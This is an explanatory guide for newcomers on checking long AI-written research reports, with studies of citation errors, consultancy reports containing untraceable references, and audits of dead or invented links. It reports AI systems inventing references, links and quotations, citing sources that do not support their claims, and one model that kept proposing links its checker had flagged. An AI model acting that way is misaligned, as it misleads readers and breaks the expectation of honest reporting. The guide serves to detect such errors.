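# How a newcomer to a field can check a long AI-written research report

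## What an AI-written research report is and how it can be wrong

An AI-written research report is a long document with references that an AI system writes after searching the web on a user's question. These systems, called research agents, use a language model to plan searches, read what they find and write the report. Vendors often sell the feature as "deep research". OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced its version in *Introducing deep research* (2025), promising a report drawing on hundreds of online sources within 5 to 30 minutes. Google, Anthropic, Perplexity and others offer similar agents.

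The reports vary a lot in size. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) covers 100 reports from each of four commercial agents. Average length ranged from roughly 900 words for Perplexity to 7,000 for Google's Gemini, and the average number of claims paired with a source ranged from 25 to 117, depending on the agent. A claim here means one checkable statement, usually a sentence.

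Many people who order a report are newcomers to its field. A newcomer can follow the plain meaning of a source but lacks the background to judge whether a claim in the field is right.

### How a research agent makes a report

An AI agent produces a research report in six steps: it plans, searches, reads, takes notes, drafts, and attaches citations. It usually repeats the first four steps several times before drafting, and it can make errors at any step.

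When planning, the agent turns the question into a list of things to find out. The typical error is to drop a condition, as when a user asks about full-time jobs and the agent plans a search for all jobs. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) traced the visible working steps of six agents on 100 questions. The five agents with visible plans left between 4 and 28 percent of the questions' conditions unaddressed. The researchers had picked questions that provoke errors, so everyday rates are probably lower.

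What an agent finds depends on what a search engine ranks highly and what the agent can open. In the blog post *Anthropic*, Willison (2025) quotes the company's account of its own research agent. Human testers noticed that early versions consistently chose content farms, sites written to rank well in search results, over academic PDFs and other authoritative pages. Anthropic added instructions about source quality, which helped. At launch, OpenAI's agent could open public web pages and the user's own files but not subscription databases, so it might see only the abstract of a paywalled article.

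AI research agents can lose information as they read and take notes. In Anthropic's design, a lead agent splits the question among three to five sub-agents, which search in parallel and send back condensed findings. If a sub-agent writes "the drug halved relapses" and omits "in patients under 30", the lead agent may never see the restriction. Agents also ignore some of the evidence they retrieve. Zhan and colleagues grouped retrieved passages by content and found that, among the most relevant quarter of the groups, agents ignored 84 percent of the small groups and 74 percent of the large ones. A relevant finding is therefore more likely to reach the report if many pages repeat it than if it appears only once.

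Invention does the most damage during drafting. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorted the failures in about 1,000 reports into 14 kinds. The most common, at 19 percent of all failures, was inventing terms, methods or references that make a report seem rigorous. Too little searching came second, at 16 percent.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models that write each reference along with its sentence from systems that add references after finishing a draft. In the paper's tests with a small model, the second method produced slightly fewer bogus citations. Anthropic's research agent has a sub-agent dedicated to citations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*.

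Even a model that cites as it writes may point to a source it did not use. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) demonstrates this with a small open model. The model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available. This method moved between 9 and 15 percent of citations on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3 percent on a fourth set drawn from web pages. The experiment shows how a true sentence can end up with a useless reference, though larger commercial agents may do better.

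An early mistake can also lead to others. If the agent notes a wrong date in its first round of searching, later searches may start from that date and collect material that fits it. Zhan and colleagues found this kind of error in fewer than 2 percent of planned steps, but in the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57 percent of the errors that led to others came in the first third of the work. A reader of the finished report sees only the last error in such a series.

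### Five questions to ask of a claim

A reader can rarely reconstruct those steps, but can ask five questions about each claim that results. These questions cover most of what can go wrong, and each is harder to answer than the one before.

| Question | Error it can expose | Can a newcomer answer it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the source exist? | Fabricated citation: a reference or link to something that never existed | Yes |
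| 2. Is the source on the topic? | Irrelevant source | Yes, with few exceptions |
| 3. Does the source state this? | Unsupported claim; misattributed number | Usually, with access to the full text |
| 4. Is the claim right? | Faithful account of a mistaken source | Seldom |
| 5. Is contrary evidence missing? | One-sided selection | No, though a search may turn some up |

A report might say, "Reflective roof paint cut household cooling bills by 23 percent in a 2021 trial in Seville," and link to a journal article. Both the claim and the article are invented for this example.

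The link opens, and a search for the title on the journal's site finds the same article, so the source exists. If the link had failed, the newcomer should still have searched for the title, because real pages move and disappear. The abstract describes roof coatings and indoor heat in Seville apartment blocks, which answers the second question.

The third takes longer. The 23 percent figure appears in the results, but it describes the electricity that air conditioners in top-floor flats used during one July. The article contains nothing about bills, other floors or other months. This is a misattributed number, a real figure attached to the wrong experiment, group, date or measure. If the article had not contained the figure, the sentence would be an unsupported claim, meaning one that its source neither states nor implies. The newcomer found the mismatch by reading two pages closely and needed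 no knowledge of buildings.

Even if the newcomer corrects the sentence to match the article, it may still be wrong. The trial compared twelve painted flats with twelve unpainted ones, and the unpainted flats faced west, into the afternoon sun. A building engineer would immediately suspect that the sun explains part of the difference. A newcomer might notice this too, but cannot rule out flaws that only a trained reader would see. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that checking a citation tests whether the source supports the claim, not whether the claim is true, and that this check cannot be used on claims without a citation. The first three questions therefore don't help with uncited claims.

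On the fifth question, the AI-written report omits two larger trials (also invented) that found almost no saving in well-insulated buildings. This omission is realistic because the agents tend to pass over findings that few pages repeat. A newcomer may find the trials by searching for "reflective roof paint no effect". If the search finds nothing, the newcomer cannot tell whether the evidence does not exist or is described by a technical term that only specialists would search for.

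A claim can fail one of these questions and still pass the next. An unsupported claim may well be true. Zhan and colleagues, for example, count cases in which an agent had found a supporting document but cited a different one. If a claim fails the third question, the cited source gives no reason to believe it, and somebody has to find a better source.

### Misses and false alarms

A checker, who may be a reader, a specialist or a second AI model, can make two kinds of mistake. A miss is a wrong claim that the checker accepts. A false alarm is a sound claim that the checker flags as "wrong" or "unsupported". The table gives made-up results for a checker who goes through 100 claims, 20 of them wrong.

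| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 14 | 6 (misses) | 20 |
| Sound claims | 10 (false alarms) | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The checker missed 6 of 20 wrong claims (30 percent) and raised false alarms on 10 of 80 sound ones (12.5 percent), so 84 of the 100 verdicts were correct. A checker who accepted every claim without reading it would get 80 correct and miss every error. Overall accuracy doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms, so a useful test of a checker has to report both.

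A stricter checker misses fewer errors but flags more sound claims. Whether a miss or a false alarm is worse depends on how the report will be used. A miss can lead to a bad decision, while a false alarm wastes time and may lead the reader to reject a true claim. In the example, 10 of the 24 flags are mistaken, so a flag is a reason to recheck a claim but doesn't prove it wrong.

Some claims can't be checked, perhaps because the source is behind a paywall. Wang and colleagues' automated fact-checker labels a claim "Unknown" when it finds too little evidence. Their headline score is the share of all statements labeled "Right", so if a report scores 80 percent, the other 20 percent may include "Unknown" claims as well as errors.

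Outside an experiment, nobody can fill in the whole table. The checker sees only the bottom row, 24 flagged and 76 accepted, and does not know how many of the 76 are wrong. Researchers get around this by mixing in known-answer claims, which they have already established to be right or wrong.

### How often human authors misstate their sources

Medical researchers have counted citation errors in their own journals since 1985. They take references from published articles, read the sources and judge whether each supports the sentence that cites it (the third question above). A major error seriously misrepresents the source. In one early example, authors made a firm statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. A minor error doesn't change the main point, as when "42 abscesses in 40 patients" becomes "42 patients".

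*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 such studies and found errors in 25.4 percent of quotations, with major errors in 11.9 percent. The update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), covered 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations. It found errors in 16.9 percent (95 percent confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0) and major errors in 8.0 percent.

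The drop from 25 to 17 percent reflects a change in how errors are counted, not an improvement in accuracy. Most of the older studies divided errors by the number of references, but articles cite each reference 1.56 times on average. An article with 50 references would then contain 78 citations, so 13 errors would be 26 percent of the references but 17 percent of the citations. When Baethge and Jergas recounted their original 28 studies per citation, they got 17.0 percent, and they found no trend over four decades. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, also counted per citation and found an error rate of 14.5 percent for original research articles.

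An error rate for AI reports is hard to interpret without this baseline. Suppose an audit finds that 17 percent of the cited claims in a report misstate their sources. That matches the ordinary rate in medical journals, so the figure alone is not a reason to discard the report. But if all of those errors were major, the report would have twice the journals' rate of major errors. The rates being compared also have to be measured the same way. Fan and colleagues check a claim with several references against each one separately, which can produce more failures than checking it against all of them together.

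The human error rate also has limitations. Results vary so much between studies that Baethge and Jergas would expect a new one to find a rate anywhere between 5 and 46 percent. The 2015 analysis excluded untraceable references, so it can't serve as a baseline for fabricated citations. An accurate citation of an invalid study still counts as correct. Human errors can also be serious, since 21 percent of the wrong quotations in an earlier study by Baethge were highly important to the article's message.

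### What a newcomer can see

A newcomer can see at once that a report reads well, is long and has many references, but these qualities are poor guides to its accuracy. Of the four agents that Fan and colleagues compared, Gemini scored highest for clarity, at 3.50 out of 4, but had the lowest share of claim-source pairs with full support, at 55 percent. OpenAI's agent scored 3.43 for clarity and 71 percent for support. Wang and colleagues ranked nine agents and found the highest share of correct statements, 82.3 percent, in reports by Manus, which came second to last for report quality. Gemini did well on both measures in that comparison, so polish is not a sign of error either.

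The length of a reference list is also a poor guide to accuracy. Baethge and Jergas found 14 studies in which the number of references was not associated with the error rate, and two in which it was. Tone can mislead too. When OpenAI launched its agent, it warned that the agent often failed to convey uncertainty accurately.

The remaining option is to open the sources, which is slow. At an assumed four minutes per claim, checking a report with 117 claim-source pairs would take nearly eight hours, even though an agent may have produced the report in half an hour. A newcomer with one hour can check about fifteen, so the practical option is a spot check, which means checking a chosen sample of claims in full instead of glancing at all of them. The sample should include some decisive claims, which are claims that would change the report's conclusion or the reader's decision if they were false.

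## Consultancy reports that cited sources nobody could find

The easiest of the five questions to answer is whether a source exists. Yet some of the world's largest consulting firms, including Deloitte, KPMG, PwC and Accenture, published reports between 2024 and 2026 with references that nobody could trace. The firms mostly admitted to errors in their references but did not accept that AI had caused them, so it remains unclear how much of the work AI did.

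### Five cases in order

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) published a Deloitte review of the computer system that enforces conditions on welfare payments. Deloitte had charged A$440,000, about US$290,000. According to Fortune (2025), Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors after reading that the review credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, with a work that does not exist. The false reference looked like a complete citation of a 2021 book about Centrelink, the welfare agency, with a publisher and page numbers, according to a press inquiry in correspondence that DEWR later published.

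Deloitte's corrected report removed a dozen references to two nonexistent works by Crawford and a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment, according to the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte AI report* (2025). Deloitte also disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that runs OpenAI's language models (Paoli, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, 2025). The firm agreed to refund part of its fee (Newsday, 2025). In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for not following appropriate review and oversight processes. An internal review attributed the mistakes to human error and drew no conclusion about AI, and the firm maintained that the report's findings and recommendations still stood. The web page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) lists further corrections on 3 February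 2026.

In November 2025 the *Independent*, a Canadian news outlet, found similar errors in a 526-page Deloitte report on health care staffing in Newfoundland and Labrador, for which the province had paid nearly $1.6 million. The report credited real researchers with papers they had not worked on. One of them, Gail Tomblin Murphy of Dalhousie University, said that the paper with her name on it did not exist and that she had worked with only three of its six other supposed authors. Another paper was cited to the *Canadian Journal of Respiratory Therapy*, but a search of the journal's database did not find it. Paoli does not say how many references were faulty in total. Deloitte Canada spoke of "a small number of citation corrections" and stood by its recommendations. It denied that AI had written the report but said staff had used AI "selectively" to support some citations. The report used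 some of the made-up papers as evidence in cost-effectiveness analyses, so correcting only the reference list would leave those analyses without the evidence they cited.

GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text and checking citations, reported that 16 of the 27 citations in a report by EY Canada were to nonexistent sources, according to Raconteur. In June 2026, GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined an October 2025 KPMG report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. Only 5 of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to a real source. Another 28 resembled a real source but had a wrong title, author or other detail, and 12 were too vague or flawed to trace. The Decoder reported that the Financial Times had verified the errors and that organizations named in the report disputed what KPMG had written about them.

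KPMG took the report off its websites, according to Futurism. A spokesperson told reporters that the firm expects its people to check AI content and sources, which Going Concern read as confirmation that the accusations had some basis. GPTZero suspects that somebody asked an AI research tool for examples of companies using AI agents and copied the results without checking them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

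In July 2026, the third part of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined four reports that PwC Middle East published between 2024 and 2026. Only four citations met GPTZero's definition of a fake, including one to a study of air quality in Riyadh. Unsupported claims were a bigger problem. One report said the governments of four named countries used a PwC product called Citizen Pulse, but none of the four cited pages mentioned the product. According to eWeek, PwC Middle East said it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations" and did not explain how the errors had arisen.

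In November 2026 GPTZero flagged 31 citations in three papers linked to Accenture. *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that 15 of them were among the 89 citations in a 2025 paper on agricultural policy, which Accenture's African arm produced with IE University. The other 16 were in two research papers by Accenture staff (7 of 102 citations and 9 of 54) that were not official company publications. Despite its headline, the article cautions against assuming that all 31 cited studies don't exist, because GPTZero also flags real publications with wrong titles, dates or authors. Accenture told the Financial Times that it had found "human error" in the agriculture paper and no evidence of AI hallucinations, meaning false output that a language model presents as fact. It promised a corrected version but declined to explain how it had reached that conclusion.

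GPTZero has a commercial interest in these findings, and it ends its KPMG and PwC investigations by inviting readers to try its citation checker. It chose the reports through an automated search for suspicious citations, so the cases don't show how common such errors are in consultancy reports. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's claim that the checker is more than 99 percent accurate. But GPTZero's own description says that the tool catches 99 of 100 flawed citations and has a higher rate of false alarms, because it flags anything it cannot verify online. The hand checks by GPTZero's staff are therefore important. For the KPMG and PwC reports, GPTZero published its verdicts on individual citations with reasons, so anyone can repeat the check.

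### What gave the reports away

Few of the clues in these reports require knowledge of welfare law, nursing or electric cars.

| Clue | Where it appeared | What a reader needs to see it |
|---|---|---|
| A real researcher credited with an unknown work | Both Deloitte reports | The researcher's publication list |
| Supposed co-authors who have never worked together | Deloitte's Canadian report | Several publication lists, or an answer from one of the authors |
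| A source older than the technology in the claim | KPMG, which cited a 2019 press release that never mentions AI for a claim that a Japanese railway uses AI agents | The date of the source |
| A link with a tracking tag that names ChatGPT | PwC | The full address of the link |
| The same fact repeated with inconsistent sources | PwC, on human error in road accidents | A careful reading of the report |
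| A study of the wrong continent | Accenture, which cited research on African cocoa for a claim about Colombia and Ecuador | The study's abstract |

These clues differ in strength. The tracking tag shows that somebody got the link from ChatGPT, but the page may be real and relevant. The accident figure was untidily sourced. PwC gave it three times, twice citing different studies and once citing nothing, but TechSpot reports that Paul Esau of GPTZero accepts that the data are not fake. A work missing from its supposed author's publication list is much stronger evidence, because researchers have a strong incentive to keep those lists complete.

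Language models tend to build a false reference from names, journals and phrases that often occur together, so the result usually fits its field. A specialist who knows the people involved may spot the mistake at once, as Rudge did. To a newcomer, the name of a real professor in the right field makes the reference look more reliable. The newcomer can still find the error, but has to look up references that seem normal.

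On 1 July 2025, three days before the date on the final report, DEWR staff told Deloitte that links in at least two footnotes led to "page not found" errors, which they listed among "initial formatting issues". The broken links may have had nothing to do with the invented works. But if staff had also searched for the titles in the other footnotes, they could have discovered without any legal training that the cited book didn't exist.

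### Looking up a reference by hand

A reader can test a reference in four steps and stop as soon as the work turns up. PwC's report on the cybersecurity of electric vehicle charging, for example, cites a 2024 paper by Alotaibi, Alghamdi and Alzahrani, "The impact of electric vehicle adoption on urban air quality in Riyadh". The reference gives the *Journal of Transport & Health*, volume 24, issue 4, pages 151 to 162, and a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that a publisher registers for a paper and that links to the paper's current web page.

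1. **Search for the exact title.** Put it in quotation marks, first in an ordinary search engine and then in a scholarly one such as Google Scholar. If nothing comes up, remove the quotation marks and try a few distinctive words with one author's surname. Only the work itself counts as a find, or a record of it from the publisher, a library or the author. Other documents may simply have copied the reference. Chatbots are no help as confirmation either, since GPTZero got Perplexity, ChatGPT and Gemini to repeat false claims from this same PwC report. GPTZero found no trace of the Riyadh paper.

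2. **Open the journal's contents page.** Go to the journal's own website, find the volume and issue, and look for the title and page numbers. Most journals show their contents lists for free, even if the articles are behind a paywall. GPTZero found no match for the Riyadh paper in the volume.

3. **Resolve the DOI.** Paste the code into the search box on the DOI Foundation's website and compare the title and authors on the page that opens with those in the reference. A made-up code may produce an error message, or it may happen to belong to another paper. A DOI that opens a page is therefore not enough, because the title has to match too. For the Riyadh reference, an error message or an unrelated paper would each agree with the first two results.

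4. **Check the named authors' publication lists.** These are usually on a university page or in ORCID, a public registry of researchers. Common surnames can make this slow, and a short email to the author may be quicker. According to International Accounting Bulletin, there was no record of the Riyadh study under the names of its supposed authors.

With results like these, the reader can treat the citation as fabricated and the claim as unsourced. A single failed check would not justify that, because search engines miss some books and older papers, journals rename their pages, and recent articles may not have an issue number yet.

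For a book, such as the one credited to Crawford, the reader can check the publisher's catalogue and a large library catalogue instead of the journal's contents page. Consultancy reports are harder to check because their references are often so short. Many of KPMG's gave only an organization, a title and a year, so the reader can do little more than search for the title and look through the organization's website. If that fails, it is fair to mark the reference "could not trace", as GPTZero did with 12 of the 45.

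### Garbled references and invented ones

A garbled reference gets details wrong but refers to a real work. PwC's cybersecurity report has one too. It names the wrong journal for a survey of electric vehicle security by Brighente and five co-authors. A reader who checked that journal's contents page wouldn't find the paper and might conclude that it was invented, but a title search finds it. GPTZero labeled this citation "Unsure" and suspected AI, but did not count it as fake.

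A reader who finds the real work behind a garbled reference can then check whether it supports the claim, which is impossible if the reference was invented. In GPTZero's tables on KPMG, whether a citation was accurate had little to do with whether its source supported the claim. Sixteen citations met GPTZero's definition of a hallucination, mostly because of wrong titles and authors, yet for six of these it found a likely source that supported the claim. Of the five accurate citations, only one fully supported its claim.

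Some faulty references resemble a real work. In *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, Naddaf and Quill describe how the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned from Google Scholar that a dental journal had cited a publication of his that he didn't recognize. Its title resembled that of a preprint (a paper posted without formal publication) that he had put online in 2021. A reader who finds a near match like this should open it and check whether it supports the claim. If it does, the reader can correct the reference and keep the claim.

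A garbled reference does not prove that AI was involved. Toby Murray, quoted in Tech Times UK, points out that ordinary citation generators such as Google Scholar also make mistakes. He adds that conference reviewers have flagged minor errors as possible hallucinations when the cause was unclear.

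## An audit of links that never existed

Checking one reference by hand can take several minutes, but a program can test thousands of web links. Research agents mostly cite web pages, so a program can measure how often they invent a source. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten systems made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two were research agents, and eight were language models with ordinary web search.

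### Live, stale and hallucinated links

The program requests each address. If the page loads, the link is live. If the server returns an error or doesn't respond, the link is dead, and the program looks for the address in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of web pages saved since 1996. A saved copy shows that the page once existed, so Rao and colleagues call the link stale. If the archive has no copy, they call the link hallucinated, because there is no sign that the page ever existed.

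Links usually go stale because web pages disappear over time. The Internet Archive cites a Pew Research Center finding that 38 percent of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later. In one case from *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a model cited a government site from memory after the site had closed.

It is harder to be sure that a link is hallucinated, because the archive is incomplete. A real page that disappears before the archive saves it looks the same as an invented one. The archive's crawlers may never have found a site, according to the Internet Archive's *Using the Wayback Machine*. Some publishers now block the crawlers because they fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archive. More than 340 local news sites in the United States limit the archive's access, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. The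 Guardian lets the crawler in but hides its articles from people and programs that search the archive, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026). A dead link to a real Guardian article could therefore look invented.

Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as conservative lower bounds, but these gaps raise the rates. Archived error pages lower them by making invented links look stale.

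### Results for ten systems

| System | Links tested | Dead | Hallucinated (dead and not in the archive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's research agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Two Claude models with search | 2,376 | 7.8–8.5% | 3.0–3.2% |
| Two Gemini models with search | 4,042 | 5.4–5.9% | 4.6–4.8% |
| Four GPT models with search | 1,421 | 5.4–8.8% | 5.4–8.8% |

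These links total 23,269, although the paper's abstract gives 53,090 for the same dataset, DRBench. It contains answers from 23 systems to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. The larger number appears to cover all 23 systems, but Rao and colleagues left out 13, including one with no text and one with a single link. Pooling the rates for the remaining ten reproduces the paper's overall results, so those results come from the 23,269 links.

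When the links are pooled this way, 10.7 percent of the research agents' links were hallucinated, compared with 4.8 percent for the models with plain search. But Google's agent supplied 73 percent of the agents' links, so it largely determines their average. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight search models. The data therefore show a problem with one agent in 2025 and don't establish that research agents in general invent more links.

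The number of dead links in a report also depends on how many links it has. Google's agent cited 113 links per question on average, so a typical report contained about 21 dead links, 15 of them hallucinated by this measure. A typical report from OpenAI's agent had 41 links, of which four were dead and one or two were hallucinated.

To compare academic fields, Rao and colleagues asked three other search-enabled models 2,177 questions written by specialists and collected 168,021 links. The share of dead links ranged from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5's share varied more, from 4.0 percent in mathematics to 17.4 percent in medicine. For this dataset, the paper does not separate stale links from hallucinated ones, so the results can't show that models invent more links in medicine. Medical sites may move or replace their pages more often.

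The results for these three models also don't suggest that citing more sources makes each citation more reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited about 11 links per question, and 4.2 percent were dead. GPT-5.1 cited 46, with 8.5 percent dead, and Claude cited 28, with 9.4 percent dead. Three models are too few to show that extra links cause errors.

### What newer models show about the archive's gaps

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied almost the same test to chat models released between February and May 2026. The hallucination rate was below 0.2 percent for GPT-5.3 and Grok 4.3, and 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (121 of 6,790 links).

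All of Claude's 6,790 links came from its search engine's results, so the model had not made them up. The 121 "hallucinated" links were therefore probably false alarms, real pages that had gone offline without being archived. Another 67 links were dead but had an archived copy. If all 188 dead links were once real pages, the archive had saved only 36 percent of them.

This matters for the older results. Suppose the archive had also saved only 36 percent of the real pages behind the dead links from Google's agent. Then about 14.6 percent of the agent's links would have gone stale, instead of the 5.2 percent counted, and the share it invented would fall from 13.3 percent to about 4 percent. The archive's coverage was probably better than that in 2025, since it had copies of 65 percent of the dead links from OpenAI's agent. With 65 percent coverage, Google's agent would have invented 10.5 percent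 of its links, and OpenAI's agent might not have invented any.

The four GPT models with search produced roughly 110 dead links, and the archive had no copy of any of them. If many of those pages had been real, the archive should have had copies of some, so gaps in the archive are a poor explanation. The models probably made up most of these addresses, though an error in extracting them from the text could produce the same result.

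Invented links seem to have become rarer, but Amani and colleagues studied ordinary chat search, so their results compare best with the 4.8 percent for the older search models. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison for research agents. Its team, at PwC, ran 14 models in the company's own research agent. For 12 of the models, more than 94 percent of links worked, and for GPT-5.4 practically all of them did. The test counts blocked and paywalled pages as failures, so the share of links to real pages was probably higher. Neither study includes models released after May 2026.

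### References without links

A model does much worse when it has to supply a reference from memory than when it can copy an address from search results. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, nearly all from 2025, by asking them for references in 40 areas of computer science. The share of invalid references ranged from 14 percent for DeepSeek to 95 percent for Tencent's Hunyuan. It was 28 percent for references dated 2000 and 99 percent for those dated 2025, so a model's recent references need the most checking. Turning on web search made no consistent difference, but the researchers used a third-party service that may not have activated the vendors' full search tools.

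Newer models still invent references when they can't search. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 medical passages and asked the models to supply it. Across five models released in 2026, 35 percent of responses cited papers that the researchers could not find. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10 percent, mainly because it declined to answer about half the time. When it did answer, it invented 21 percent of its references.

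Even when the models in this test named a real paper with a working identifier, they got the list of authors right only 52 percent of the time. They typically gave the correct first author and made up the others. A list of co-authors who could not have worked together is therefore a reason to search for the title, but the paper may still be real.

Some invalid references get into print, as the consultancy reports showed. Xu and colleagues ran 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers at AI and computer security conferences through a program that searched for each title. The program flagged 2,530 references, and 16 assistants checked them by hand over about a month. More than half, 1,301, were real publications, and another 490 were websites or other nonacademic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid and appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07 percent of the papers checked. That share was 1.61 percent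 in 2025, up from an average of 0.89 percent in the previous five years.

The timing fits the spread of AI writing tools but doesn't prove that they were responsible. People also copy errors from one another. Sixteen papers cited a real study, AugMix, under the same wrong title, and the researchers traced the error to the "cite" button on a conference website.

Peer review offers little protection against such errors. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. The sample is too small for a reliable percentage, but a newcomer can't safely assume that a reviewer has looked up the references.

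### A tool that lets models check their own links

Rao and colleagues turned their test into a free program called urlhealth. According to its PyPI page, the program gives each link one of four labels. A link is "live" if the page loads. If the server returns error 404 ("not found"), the program checks the archive and labels the link "dead" if it finds a copy or "likely hallucinated" if it doesn't. If there is any other error or the connection fails, the link is "unknown".

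The researchers then let three models use the program while answering 435 of the specialists' questions. The models could test their links and replace the bad ones before giving a final answer. The reported share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These results are slightly too favorable. The 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1 appears to leave out another 1.8 percent of links that the program labeled "likely hallucinated", which would bring the total to 2.4 percent. The program also labeled between 10 and 20 percent of the models' final links "unknown". When Rao and colleagues opened 600 unknown links from an earlier run in a real browser, 11 percent were dead. At a similar rate, another 1 or 2 percent of the links in the corrected answers would be dead. The improvement is still large.

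How well this works also depends on the model. The smaller GPT-5 nano used the program but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, and 7.5 percent of its final links were still bad. So even if a vendor says its agent checks links, the agent may not act on the results.

### Checking a link by hand

A reader can do the same check without installing anything. If a link opens, the reader should make sure that it leads to the page the report describes, because some sites respond to a made-up address by showing their home page. If the browser shows "page not found", the reader can remove any stray punctuation from the end of the link and look up the address in the Wayback Machine. A saved copy shows that the page existed, unless the copy is only of an error message, and the reader can check the claim against it.

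If the archive has no copy, the reader should search for the page's title and, for an article or a book, run the same journal, library and author checks as for any other reference. If every search fails, the source was probably made up. A missing archive copy alone is not enough to conclude that, as Claude's 121 links showed.

A page that asks for a password, a payment or proof that the visitor is human is not evidence that the source was made up. Publishers often block automated visitors, so a program may receive error 403 ("access refused"). Rao and colleagues opened 383 links with this error in a real browser, and only one was dead. Reddit also limits automated requests, and GPT-5.1 had cited it 15,273 times. If the researchers had counted all those links as dead, the model's rate of dead links would have risen from 8.5 to 26.7 percent. The title and abstract of a paywalled article are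 usually free and are enough to show that the source exists.

A link check takes about a minute and catches the most visible kind of error, but it doesn't show whether the linked page supports the claim. An agent can pass the check by replacing a dead link with any page that loads. Rao and colleagues did not check whether the replacement pages supported the sentences that cited them. In the test by Onweller and colleagues, many of the working links led to pages that didn't support the claims they were cited for.

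## Working links under claims the source does not support

Onweller and colleagues measured how often a working link leads to a page that supports the claim. They ran three tests on each citation from the 14 models in their study.

### Three tests for each citation

The study used 130 questions from two existing test sets. A program split each report into sentences, paired each sentence with its links and tried to open the linked pages. A language model then judged whether each page covered the sentence's topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

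*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same PwC team, gives an example. A report describes the Taylor series as a finite sum of terms and cites an online calculus textbook. The link works and the textbook covers Taylor series, so the citation passes the first two tests. It fails the third because the textbook defines Taylor series as infinite sums.

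| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all scored above 94 percent for links and above 80 percent for topic, but only 39 to 77 percent for support. Newer models were not always better, as Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2. The three open models in the study scored 24 to 51 percent for support and often failed to produce a cited report at all.

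### What counts as a failure

Several of the study's rules lower the support rate. The judge gave a sentence no credit if the page contradicted it, didn't mention the fact or left it uncertain. GPT-5.4's support rate of 47.7 percent therefore doesn't mean the other 52.3 percent of its claims were false, or even that the sources contradicted them.

The program also applies each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. If a paragraph has three sentences and one link at the end, the program tests all three against the linked page. Writers often use references this way, but the opening sentence may be background that the model never took from the page. The program also tests a sentence with several links against each page separately, as Fan and colleagues do, which can add failures.

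Such rules can change a result a lot. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured how often models back clinical claims with word-for-word quotes. The share of GPT-4.1 mini's claims counted as cited rose from 48 to 86 percent as the researchers accepted citations further from the claim.

The judge may also have missed supporting facts on long pages. For the topic test, it received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. The paper doesn't say whether the same limit applied to the support test. If it did, the judge would have treated any fact further down the page as absent.

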